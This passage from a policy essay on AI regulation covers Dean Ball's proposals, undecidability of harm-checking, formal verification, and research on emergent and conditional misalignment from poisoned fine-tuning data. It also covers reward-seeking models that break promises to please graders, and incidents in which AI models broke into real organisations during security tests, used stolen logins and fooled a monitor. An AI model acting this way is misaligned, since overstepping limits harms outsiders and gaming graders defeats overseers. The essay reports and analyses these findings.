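Competition could reward the most lenient body. To counter this, Ball proposes that if the commission revoked a negligent body's licence, every developer certified by that body would lose protection. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid lax regulators. The FRONTIER Act, a bill, also provides for competing verifiers with revocable licences, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow.

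The protection from lawsuits rests on a comparison with other basic services. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company just because the criminal used a telephone. But an AI model, unlike a telephone, can write the fraudster's script. Ball would keep developers liable for the actions of systems they control, such as an agent that escapes from a test and defrauds strangers. On that principle, OpenAI would have had no protection for the break-in at Hugging Face.

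A developer has a financial reason to join if meeting the standards costs less than the liability it expects to avoid. If C is the cost, p the chance of a large judgment and L the size of that judgment, the condition is C < pL. With C at $20 million, p at 1 in 100 and L at $5 billion, the developer would avoid $50 million in expected liability, which is more than the cost, so it should join.

Leicht, in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, supports the general approach but thinks this incentive could fail when it matters most. A company that believes its next model will transform the world may not care about a lawsuit several years later, and might opt out. The scheme also works only if developers continue to fear liability. If legislators made liability law more reasonable, L would fall and fewer developers would join. Governments would therefore need to keep their own power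 to intervene before a release, along with staff who understand the models. Leicht worries that they would let this expertise decline once private bodies did the daily work.

Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objects that verifiers of this kind examine whole systems, which is an indirect way to prevent the misuse of specific capabilities. The objection is persuasive if misuse is the only concern, since testing for biological advice is simpler than auditing everything a company does. It is less persuasive for stolen training methods or misalignment, which may not show up in a test of any one capability.

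### The argument after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained a model called Mythos and would not release it generally, because it was too good at breaking into software. Companies including JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft joined a project to repair the flaws Mythos had found. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* considers what governments should do about such models.

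He opposed nationalising the AI companies, partly because foreign nationals make up as much as half of the research staff at the leading laboratories and a secret government project might be unable to employ them. He also opposed a licensing agency like the one for medicines, because he doubted that one agency could master all the kinds of risk that general-purpose models pose, and because both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on it. But he thought Mythos had shown that governments could not leave AI alone the way the United States had largely left computers and the internet alone. He recommended national disclosure rules for the gravest risks, more government testing, and private organisations that would check whether companies' safeguards were as good as the companies claimed.

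His objection to licensing is strongest against an agency responsible for every risk, and weaker against testing for a few named dangers, as Amodei proposed in June. Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos, but the disclosure and verification he recommends would not necessarily stop a less cautious company from releasing a similar model.

The White House then intervened over Mythos, although it had no specific legal power to block a release. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Ball calling the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". A country that declines to pass a licensing law may therefore still end up with licensing, but without published criteria.

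Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball* reported that Ball would join OpenAI on July 6, 2026 to lead a team on frontier AI policy. The job gives him an interest in the outcome, because his proposals would impose duties on OpenAI and could also shield it from lawsuits. He published them before he took the job, so it is a better reason for caution about what he has written since than about the proposals.

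### A general constraint on a few companies

Entity-based regulation is a general limit, because the developer's duties apply whatever people use its models for. The comparison with banks can obscure this, because a bank's regulator supervises a company in one domain, while a frontier developer's duties would apply to work that reaches every domain.

Binding the developer avoids some of the usual objections to general constraints. A hospital, a student or a startup could use AI without any new paperwork. The difficulty of defining AI, which worried the Stanford panel, also matters less, because a company that spends $5 billion a year on general-purpose models is covered even if lawyers disagree about how to classify a tenth of that spending. The panel also worried that risks differ between domains, but security, testing and internal use are concerns for a developer whatever its customers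 do.

Someone who thinks general constraints are too burdensome could therefore accept this one. But the proposal assumes that serious risks remain after every domain has good rules, so someone who thinks domain rules are enough could not accept it.

### Four hard cases

A small company with a very capable model would escape the sample trigger. Ball estimated in 2025 that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $1 billion to develop today would cost $100 million next year and $10 million the year after, so companies far below the threshold could soon develop capabilities the law had treated as dangerous. The Center for Data Innovation warns that models with identical capabilities may be subject to different rules.

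A second trigger, based on performance, would help. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests sorting developers by their models' test results when the aim is to prevent the misuse of particular capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Either approach could cover the small company, but a developer might then avoid testing its own models, so someone else would have to test them.

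A developer can't fulfil most of these duties once a model's weights are public. A law can require the developer to assess the risks before publication, but afterwards the developer can't monitor the copies or keep their safeguards in place. In 2025, Ball thought the benefits of such open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, though he said this could change. In 2026, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi, he called open models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage investment in frontier development. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) disputes this claim. If Ball is right, entity-based regulation has a further problem, because fewer companies would spend enough to trigger it while capable models kept circulating.

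Ball and Ramakrishnan concede they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. Strict limits on possessing or using models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, they favour heavy spending on protecting essential services, but they would still regulate the leading companies because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first.

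A state laboratory is difficult to bind for a different reason. The sample trigger covers any "individual or entity", which might include a public body, but a fine would only move money from one part of the government to another, and the threat of lawsuits may have little effect. A legislature could use budgets and inspectors instead. Leicht warns that a government might also exempt companies that work closely with it, on the grounds that private auditors cannot keep military secrets. The most powerful models could then face the least outside scrutiny. Domestic law cannot reach a foreign government's laboratory at all.

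The remaining case is a large company whose products are harmless. If it spends $2 billion on systems that only predict the shapes of proteins, the sample definition excludes it, because they do not perform a wide range of tasks. If it spends the same amount on a general-purpose model and sells only a story app, the law covers it. Covering it is reasonable for duties such as security, since a thief who stole the model could use it for more than writing stories. Compliance would also be affordable, since $20 million a year is 1% of the company's research budget. Nuclear-style inspection would be much harder to justify without evidence that the model could do serious harm, and that evidence would have to come from testing the model.

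## What the theory of computation shows about checking machines in advance

Many proposals for general limits depend on somebody checking an AI system before people use it. The ideal checker would be a program that could always tell correctly whether any other program will do harm. No such program can exist, for a reason that goes back to Turing's work in 1936. This is a weak argument for strict limits on advanced AI or for giving up on checking it, but the details help to show which machines people can check and which they can't.

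### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten, and others run forever, such as one whose only instruction is to go back to the beginning. The halting problem is to decide, for any program p and any input x, whether p will eventually stop when run on x. Running p and waiting settles the question only if p stops. If p is still running after a year, it might stop the next day or never.

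Turing proved that the halting problem is undecidable. The proof starts by supposing the opposite:

1. Suppose a program H solves the halting problem. Given p and x, H always finishes, and it answers "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if it doesn't.
2. Use H to write another program, D. The input to D is the text of some program p, and D uses H to find out whether p would stop if its input were its own text.
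3. If H answers "yes", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D loops for ever. If H answers that D will not stop, D stops.

H is wrong about D in both cases, so no program can do what H was supposed to do. A program can take its own text as input, just as a program that counts words can count the words in its own code.

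The theorem rules out a program that is right about every case. A program can still be right about many cases, as *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out, but it must fail on infinitely many others. People can also settle a particular case by proof. For example, a program could search for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about prime numbers, and stop if it found one. For more than 160 years nobody knew whether such a program would ever stop. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude, which means the program would never stop. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of the programs that checked the proof have themselves been proved never to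 accept an incorrect proof.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply Turing's result to harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They generously assume that somebody has already defined harm precisely enough for a computer to use.

For any program T and input I, we can write a program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T finishes, carries out a harmful act, such as cutting off the power to a hospital. T only rearranges symbols, so running it hurts nobody. HaltHarm therefore does harm if and only if T finishes on I.

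No program can tell, for every program and input, whether harm would follow. If one could, anyone could use it to solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. To find out whether a program T stops on input I, they would write HaltHarm, a program that runs T on I and then causes harm, and submit it to the harm-checker. HaltHarm would cause harm exactly when T stops, so they could tell from the checker's answer whether T stops.

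The same construction works if HaltHarm ends by playing a song instead. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof of the general version in 1953. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether that program has it.

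To prove this, suppose that a program that never gives any output lacks the property, and that some program Q has it. We can then build a program that first runs T on I, discards the result, and then runs Q on its own input. If T stops, the new program behaves exactly like Q and has the property. If T runs for ever, the new program never gives any output and lacks the property. Anyone who could decide the property could therefore solve the halting problem. If the program with no output has the property, the same argument works with a Q that lacks it.

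Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude from Rice's theorem that people may be unable to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived. They think the theorem applies because some programs would be superintelligent and others are not.

### Where Fox disagrees

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024), a physicist at the University of Colorado, disputes their use of Rice's theorem. He points out that the theorem covers only traits that depend entirely on a program's outputs. If two programs give the same output for every input, they must both have such a trait or both lack it. Many traits also depend on how somebody wrote the program, such as whether it has exactly 50 lines, which a checker can find out by counting.

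Fox agrees that if harm lies only in a program's outputs, Rice's theorem applies and nobody can build a general harm-checker, but he doubts that harm lies only there. His main example is whether a machine is "contained", meaning that it leaks no dangerous information. Two programs might give identical answers to every gardening question, while one of them also writes a missile launch code into its memory each time and erases it before replying. Anyone who can see the memory can copy the code, so only the other program is contained. Fox argues that intelligence also depends on more than outputs, since a chatbot that took a year over each reply would hardly count as intelligent, however good the replies were.

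Fox does not show that these traits are decidable, and he suspects that containment is undecidable anyway. A trait can depend on how a program is written and still be undecidable. One example is having an even number of lines and stopping on every input. Whether a program stops on every input is undecidable, but a checker for the combined trait could decide it if people first added a blank line to any program with an odd number of lines.

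His reply weakens the HaltHarm proof less than it weakens the argument about superintelligence, because the HaltHarm proof doesn't use Rice's theorem. It assumes only that running T is harmless in itself. That assumption may fail under Fox's definition of containment, since T might write the launch code into memory while running, and HaltHarm would then be unsafe even if T never stopped. But the proof still holds if the harm is a definite act after T stops, such as cutting off a hospital's power.

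Fox argues that a self-driving bus that takes too long to decide what to do in an emergency is not a moral machine, even if it would eventually have made the right choice. Setting a time limit also makes safety easier to check. If a safety rule requires a program to finish within a million steps on a given input without producing any forbidden output, a checker can simulate a million steps and look at the result. HaltHarm is no longer an obstacle, because a program that runs for ever also breaks the rule. The checker still has to repeat the test for every input the program might receive, and there may be far too many.

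### Why the theorem favours neither side

The proof does not refer to intelligence. T can be any program and the harmful act can be a single command, so the theorem covers the simplest accounting software as much as the most advanced AI. Nobody can build a perfect harm-checker for ordinary software either, so the theorem would matter even if nobody ever built AGI, although Yuan (2021) quotes Alfonseca as saying that it would then become "just a theoretical exercise". The theorem also differs from Landgrebe and Smith's claim that nobody can model a mind, because it would hold even if somebody could.

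This generality makes the theorem a poor reason to single out advanced AI. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved that opening a smartphone app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people use smartphones every day. The theorem is also a poor reason to leave everything to domain regulators. If a medical regulator wanted one program that could check all possible medical software for harm, that program would fail on HaltHarm too.

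Alfonseca and colleagues connect the theorem with superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program. Predicting what it will do would then require predicting every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, observes that a person with paper and a pencil can also carry out any program, but people choose their calculations for a reason. Engineers could also design an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

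That design is less attractive in 2026, when agents routinely write and run new programs. But each of those is a particular program, and the theorem doesn't rule out examining it before it runs. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, but particular statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

A regulator could rely on an imperfect checker that returns either "proved safe" or "don't know", and refuse every program not proved safe. This checker would never approve a program that breaks the safety rule, though it would reject some harmless ones. The regulator could also make the developer supply the proof. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is mechanical, because each step has to follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. A law that forbids any AI system without a proof of safety is therefore compatible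 with the theory of computation. Whether a developer could comply depends on the system and on how the law defines "safety".

### Which programs people can check

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot fully control advanced AI. But he accepts that engineers can completely verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe. The game has few positions, and the program can only make moves.

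Some useful programs are nearly as simple. Suppose a lender's tool approves or refuses a loan based on the answers to ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and a computer can try them all in a moment. If one question is whether the applicant is married, and the law forbids the lender from considering that, a regulator can compare the 512 pairs of applicants who differ only in that answer. If the two applicants in every pair get the same decision, the tool obeys the rule.

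With 60 questions there are more than 10¹⁸ possible sets of answers, and testing them all at a million a second would take about 36,500 years. A proof can avoid this testing. If the program never reads the answer about marriage, no decision can depend on it, however many other questions there are. Such proofs use the structure the programmer gave the program.

A large language model has far more inputs and much less of that structure. If its vocabulary contains 100,000 words and parts of words, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible requests that are 1,000 items long. If the developer limits the length of requests and replies, there are finitely many cases, so questions about which replies the model gives are decidable in principle, but no computer will ever check every case. A proof that covered them all at once would have to rely on some pattern in the model's billions of numbers, which nobody can yet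 fully interpret.

People who favour task-specific systems can fairly cite this as an advantage of narrow designs. But a system can belong to a single application domain and still be very hard to check. A program that reads X-rays may have only two outputs, "tumour" and "no tumour", but if each image has a million pixels in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 2.4 million digits. That is many more images than there were requests in the last example, and no one can write down exactly which of them show a tumour.

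### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Until recently, even quite small proofs about software took experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Alfonseca and colleagues wrote in 2021 that such methods worked only for highly restricted kinds of program, such as train schedulers.

That description is out of date. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 software libraries taken from a Google project that tests open-source software. The proofs run to 180 million lines, as Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

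The work began with existing fuzzing tests, in which a computer feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing can reveal a fault but cannot show that there are none, because it never tries every input. Claude turned the tests into mathematical statements about what the program must never do, then proved those statements for 239 entry points, the places where other software can call on a library. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. When Claude found a bug, it repaired the code and proved the repaired version correct. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes one bug in image-decoding software that ordinary testing had missed. It appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

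Typically, a proof shows that a test program built from one of the libraries cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proofs cover programs that do one thing at a time on a particular type of chip, in a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Errors can still occur outside what a proof covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a verified file-compression program that ran on Lean, a language for writing proofs and programs. The author tested the program on many automatically generated inputs and found a memory error in the underlying Lean software, which the proof had not covered.

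### Why harmlessness is different

Memory safety has an exact definition. If a program may use a block of n memory cells that starts at address b, then whenever it reads or writes an address a in that block, it must be true that

b ≤ a < b + n.

The definition refers only to the program and the chip, not to who uses the program or why, so it is the same for a hospital's software as for a computer game's.

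No comparable formula exists for a harmless reply. Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing email would be harmless if a colleague had sent it. To prove that a model never helps a criminal, someone would have to describe mathematically every way its words could lead to harm. Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that such a description already existed, but for real systems, producing it may be the hardest part. Claude could prove that the software running a chatbot has no memory errors, but the chatbot could still write the phishing email.

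Developers can prove some narrower things about a model's replies. For example, they could add a final step that compares each reply with a list of forbidden recipes and deletes any exact copy. They could then prove fairly easily that the system never prints those recipes word for word. The proof would not cover the same instructions in different words, which would be just as useful to a poisoner.

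An experiment by Anthropic shows how much depends on knowing what to prove. Researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old versions of four software projects containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the software was supposed to follow. When the researchers told the model which rule to check, it found all 21 by trying to write informal proofs that the code was correct. When it had to work out the rules from the code, the same method found only eight, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). When the model reviewed the code without attempting a proof, it found 20 bugs with the rules and 11 without them.

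Models are getting better at working out the rules. Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model, found 15 of the bugs by reviewing the code without being told the rules, though it may have remembered some of the bugs from its training data. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a set of programming exercises. But a programming exercise has a definite correct answer, whereas people disagree about what counts as harm, and even a perfectly clear definition written by a model would not settle that disagreement.

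The October proofs therefore support requiring proofs of particular properties, in any domain, more strongly than they support requiring proof that a frontier model is safe. A law could reasonably demand proof that a pacemaker's software has no memory errors, but demanding proof that a general-purpose model is harmless would at present amount to banning such models.

### Doctorow's computer that runs everything except the unwanted programs

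The writer and campaigner Cory Doctorow raised a related problem in *The Coming War on General Computation* (2011). He argued that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except the ones somebody dislikes. He was thinking mainly of music and film companies, which wanted computers that would not copy their work, but he expected other industries and governments to make similar demands.

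In an essay based on the talk, Doctorow (2012) compares wheels with cars. Bank robbers escape on wheels, but no legislature would try to invent a wheel that works for everybody except robbers. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without a phone is still a car. Doctorow thinks a computer is more like the wheel, though lawmakers tend to see a program as a feature they can remove, like the phone. When a company sells a computer as an "appliance" for one job, the machine can usually still run any program, but the company has added hidden software to stop its owner from doing so. Sony once put such software on 6 million music CDs. It installed itself secretly, blocked copying and stayed hidden from the computer's owner.

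Rice's theorem supports part of this, since no program can recognise every unwanted program from its behaviour. But a computer can easily be set to run only programs on an approved list. Doctorow objects to such a computer on political grounds, because whoever keeps the list controls what the owner can do.

Some domain constraints require what Doctorow thinks nobody can do, such as making a general-purpose model that answers every question except medical ones. His argument therefore only partly supports people who want domain constraints alone, although it favors punishing bank robbers over restricting the wheels on their getaway cars. Doctorow also describes how a domain regulator came close to restricting computers in general. Radio rules were based on the assumption that a radio's properties are fixed when it leaves the factory. New radios could change from a baby monitor to an air traffic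 control transmitter by loading different software, so the US Federal Communications Commission asked whether it should require all such radios to contain locked-down computers.

The comparison with a computer is also imperfect, because a model already has its skills on release and its developer can try to leave out dangerous ones. Many general constraints don't require any machine to distinguish good uses from bad ones. For example, a developer can protect a model from theft or report what it can do without restricting anybody's computer. Doctorow's argument is much stronger against a ban on possessing a model that people have already downloaded. To enforce that ban thoroughly, a government might need every personal computer to block the model, which is the kind of restriction Doctorow warned about.

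## Whether harmful behaviour stays within one application

Nobody can test a large language model on every possible request, so a regulator has to rely on a sample, and a medical regulator will take its sample from medicine. That is enough if a model's faults stay in the domain where they arise and do their harm in a product that some regulator can inspect. The view that domain constraints are enough on their own depends on this assumption. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need it, because they limit their claim mostly to misuse.

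### Insecure code and unrelated answers

The best-known evidence against the assumption that harmful behaviour stays within one application comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues (2025). They further trained existing models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the models about subjects unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), reports that some answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly or supported wiping out humanity. The training examples contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

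GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked for bringing out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen before the experiment, the rate was 6%, according to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026). The lower figure is the fairer estimate, though it would still be alarming in a product with millions of users. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model anyone can download.

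Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code and did not make the models misaligned on other subjects, so training on code is not enough to cause the problem. The other contained the same insecure replies, but the users explained that they needed flawed code for teaching, and this set did not seem to cause the problem either. Since the code was identical, the difference came from what the request implied about the reply. Giordani later measured how each set would change a model's numbers during training and found that the two would often change them in unrelated or even opposite directions.

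Suppose a company trains a model further on the company's own badly written code, then lets customers ask the model for advice. An inspector who tested the model only on programming would find the bad code but might miss the bad advice.

### When the effect appears

Later experiments suggest the result is less universal. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. They trained each model twice on insecure code and twice on secure code, and counted it as misaligned if the insecure code made its other answers significantly worse than the secure code did. Only two of the 12 were misaligned both times, and three more were misaligned once.

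The two consistent cases were also among the largest models, each with more than 200 billion adjustable numbers. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting that alignment fell after training on insecure code in all four models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two very large Qwen models). If size does make the effect more likely, the low rate among small models should do little to reassure a legislator worried about the most advanced models.

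Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late in training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill after 8 of 40 steps, and its other answers were not yet significantly worse. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have prevented it while keeping at least 90% of the skill.

A supporter of domain constraints can reply that a bank could follow this advice without any law about models, but the bank would need to know when to stop training. Schreiber and Goldstein found the stopping points by testing the models on deception, violence, power-seeking and other subjects unrelated to code. Testing only coding would have shown only that the training was working.

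Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer better support for the domain view. They thought the fault might weaken as a question becomes less like the training examples. To check, they ran the original model on 822 questions and recorded its internal activity as a list of numbers for each one. If **a** is the list for a question and **c** is the average list for the training examples, the distance between them is

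d = 1 − (**a** · **c**) / (|**a**| |**c**|).

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. After the bad training, questions closer to the examples tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the correlation between the distance and harmfulness rankings averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean that a closer question always got a more harmful answer.

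So the fault does weaken with distance, but this is distance between patterns inside a model, which don't follow the boundaries between regulators. When Li and colleagues kept the content of the training examples but changed the format, for instance by rewriting medical advice as computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5%. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced very similar internal changes, while training on bad medical advice and on insecure code produced almost unrelated ones. A medical regulator and a financial regulator might therefore face the same fault, even though neither is responsible for the other's domain.

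### Faults that appear only with a cue

Several researchers have suggested diluting the bad examples with good ones. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by training GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe. The model then gave no misaligned answers when a user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

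At that rate, 50 answers to the fishing question would include at least one misaligned answer about 99% of the time (1 − 0.913⁵⁰). But a tester who never mentioned fish or the sea could ask thousands of questions without getting a misaligned answer.

Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with insecure code. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the training set, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25% when they told it to format its answers as Python code. Training a model on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation after the insecure code didn't remove the problem. A model trained on the comparison set, in which users wanted flawed code for teaching, also gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned an educational purpose, so that set was less harmless than it had seemed in 2025.

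These results are useful to both sides. Testing a fishing app with the kind of messages anglers send could reveal a fault that a general safety test would miss, which is a good argument for regulators to test in the real setting. But the bad answers were not about recipes, so a food regulator who checked only for poison would have learned about only one symptom of a wider problem.

Nobody sensible would choose to train a model on poisonous recipes, but developers train on more text than anyone can read, so bad examples can get in by accident or because somebody put them there. As little as 5% insecure code in the training data was enough to leave models misaligned when they had to answer in the Python format.

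Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a villainous character the model had already learned to imitate. Giordani thinks it weakens earlier safety training, because the retrained model was about as likely to produce a harmful sentence as the version that had never had safety training. Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general switch to an evil character, since telling a model to act evil doesn't produce the same pattern of distances. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that some results may come from accidental features of the data. In that study, a few good examples seemed to correct the model almost at once, but much of the effect depended on the length of the replies.

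Domingues and colleagues consider the cause an open question, because each explanation rests on different models and data. To make comparisons easier, they tested eight open models on 13 harmful training sets using one procedure. When they replaced the harmful replies with good ones but kept the questions, the effect almost disappeared, so it is unlikely to come from the questions alone. They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could go wrong in different ways. For example, one might deceive people more often while another might discriminate more. A hospital or a lender could therefore learn little from a model's single score about which harm to look for.

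### Models that side with the grader

Emergent misalignment starts with bad examples, but a model can also pick up an unwanted trait from ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what the developer wants or to do whatever the grader rewards, and nobody can tell which it has learned as long as the two agree.

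In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other set reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise the model had made to a supervisor.

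The measure is the difference between how often the two copies broke the promise. If the documents made no difference, the gap would be about zero. If the model followed the company's leaders, the gap would be negative. The researchers applied the test to an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI model, taken from the same training run:

| Version of o3 | Promise broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
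|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tendency also appeared in trivial matters. Højmark and colleagues invented documents about the grader's preferences in coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. Versions from later in the run followed the grader's preferences more than earlier ones did. The balance between users and developers changed much less, so the models had not simply become more obedient in general. They also tested a different OpenAI model, in a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

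The habit affects both quotation marks and promises, so it is not confined to one task. But nearly all of this evidence comes from programming or similar work, and Højmark and colleagues describe the trait as something a model has in a given range of situations and may lack in others. They also used versions of o3 that had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the version the public used. Someone who favours domain constraints could reasonably say that nobody has found the trait in a hospital's record-keeping software, and that the hospital should test for it there.

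That reply has a weakness, because a regulator's approval test also grades the model. A model that behaves well when there are signs that a grader will reward good behaviour could pass the test and then behave differently on the ward. The same is true of a general test before release, so the finding doesn't favour either kind of regulator, but it does mean that both should keep monitoring systems after approving them. The finding also gives some support to Christiano's view that current training methods produce models that aim for high scores.

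### Break-ins during tests

In 2026 some harm occurred before there was any product to regulate. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and on July 30 it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations during security tests. It later found a fourth incident from January.

All four tests asked a model to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a secret piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but an outside company that built the tests had left a connection open by mistake. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional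 target. An unreleased research model entered outsiders' accounts but stopped once it recognised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

At first Anthropic regarded these as mainly operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It changed its mind after investigating more closely. Its September assessment identified two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

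Anthropic mainly reviewed the models' actions and stated reasons. It also restarted models partway through an incident with altered evidence to see how their behaviour changed. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 was more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to continue if there were signs that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model continued in most of the repeated runs, so it may have stopped by chance in the original incident.

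The original three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This low rate offers limited reassurance because most of those runs did not present the same incentive. Anthropic built a simulated test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because those models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

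Other companies had similar incidents. OpenAI's test agents had already broken into Hugging Face. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a break-in by one of its models. In *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026), the Indian Express reported that Google's model had entered three companies' systems. Incidents at four developers are hard to blame on a peculiarity of one company's model, but they could have a common cause in the way the industry runs its tests.

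Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, treats the break-ins at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests as failures of containment that familiar security practices could have prevented, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. It also found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they did, worked together or pursued any aim beyond the exercise, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has told a model to carry out an attack.

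On this reading, security testing is itself a domain and needs its own rules. A regulator could require companies to disconnect test machines from the internet, list the permitted targets and keep a person ready to stop the run. None of Anthropic's four sets of instructions listed the systems the model was allowed to attack, so the list alone would have been an improvement. The proposal is sensible and doesn't require anybody to decide how dangerous AI is in general. But a rule about testing would bind every frontier developer, whatever its customers did, so it would work as a general constraint even if the law classified testing as a domain.

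Isolation also leaves the models' behaviour unchanged. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. An accidental connection therefore cannot explain that case. Anthropic had also seen biased reasoning outside security work. In a business exercise, Claude Fable 5 found excuses for fixing prices, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. During its own incident, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account, which is a small example of the instrumental convergence that worries Arbel and colleagues.

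The assessment is weaker evidence about causes than about events, because Anthropic was examining its own models and could not find a single root cause. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic admitted that its tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It also admitted that one of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. A domain regulator that relied on a model's own explanations could make the same mistake.

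### Research inside the developer

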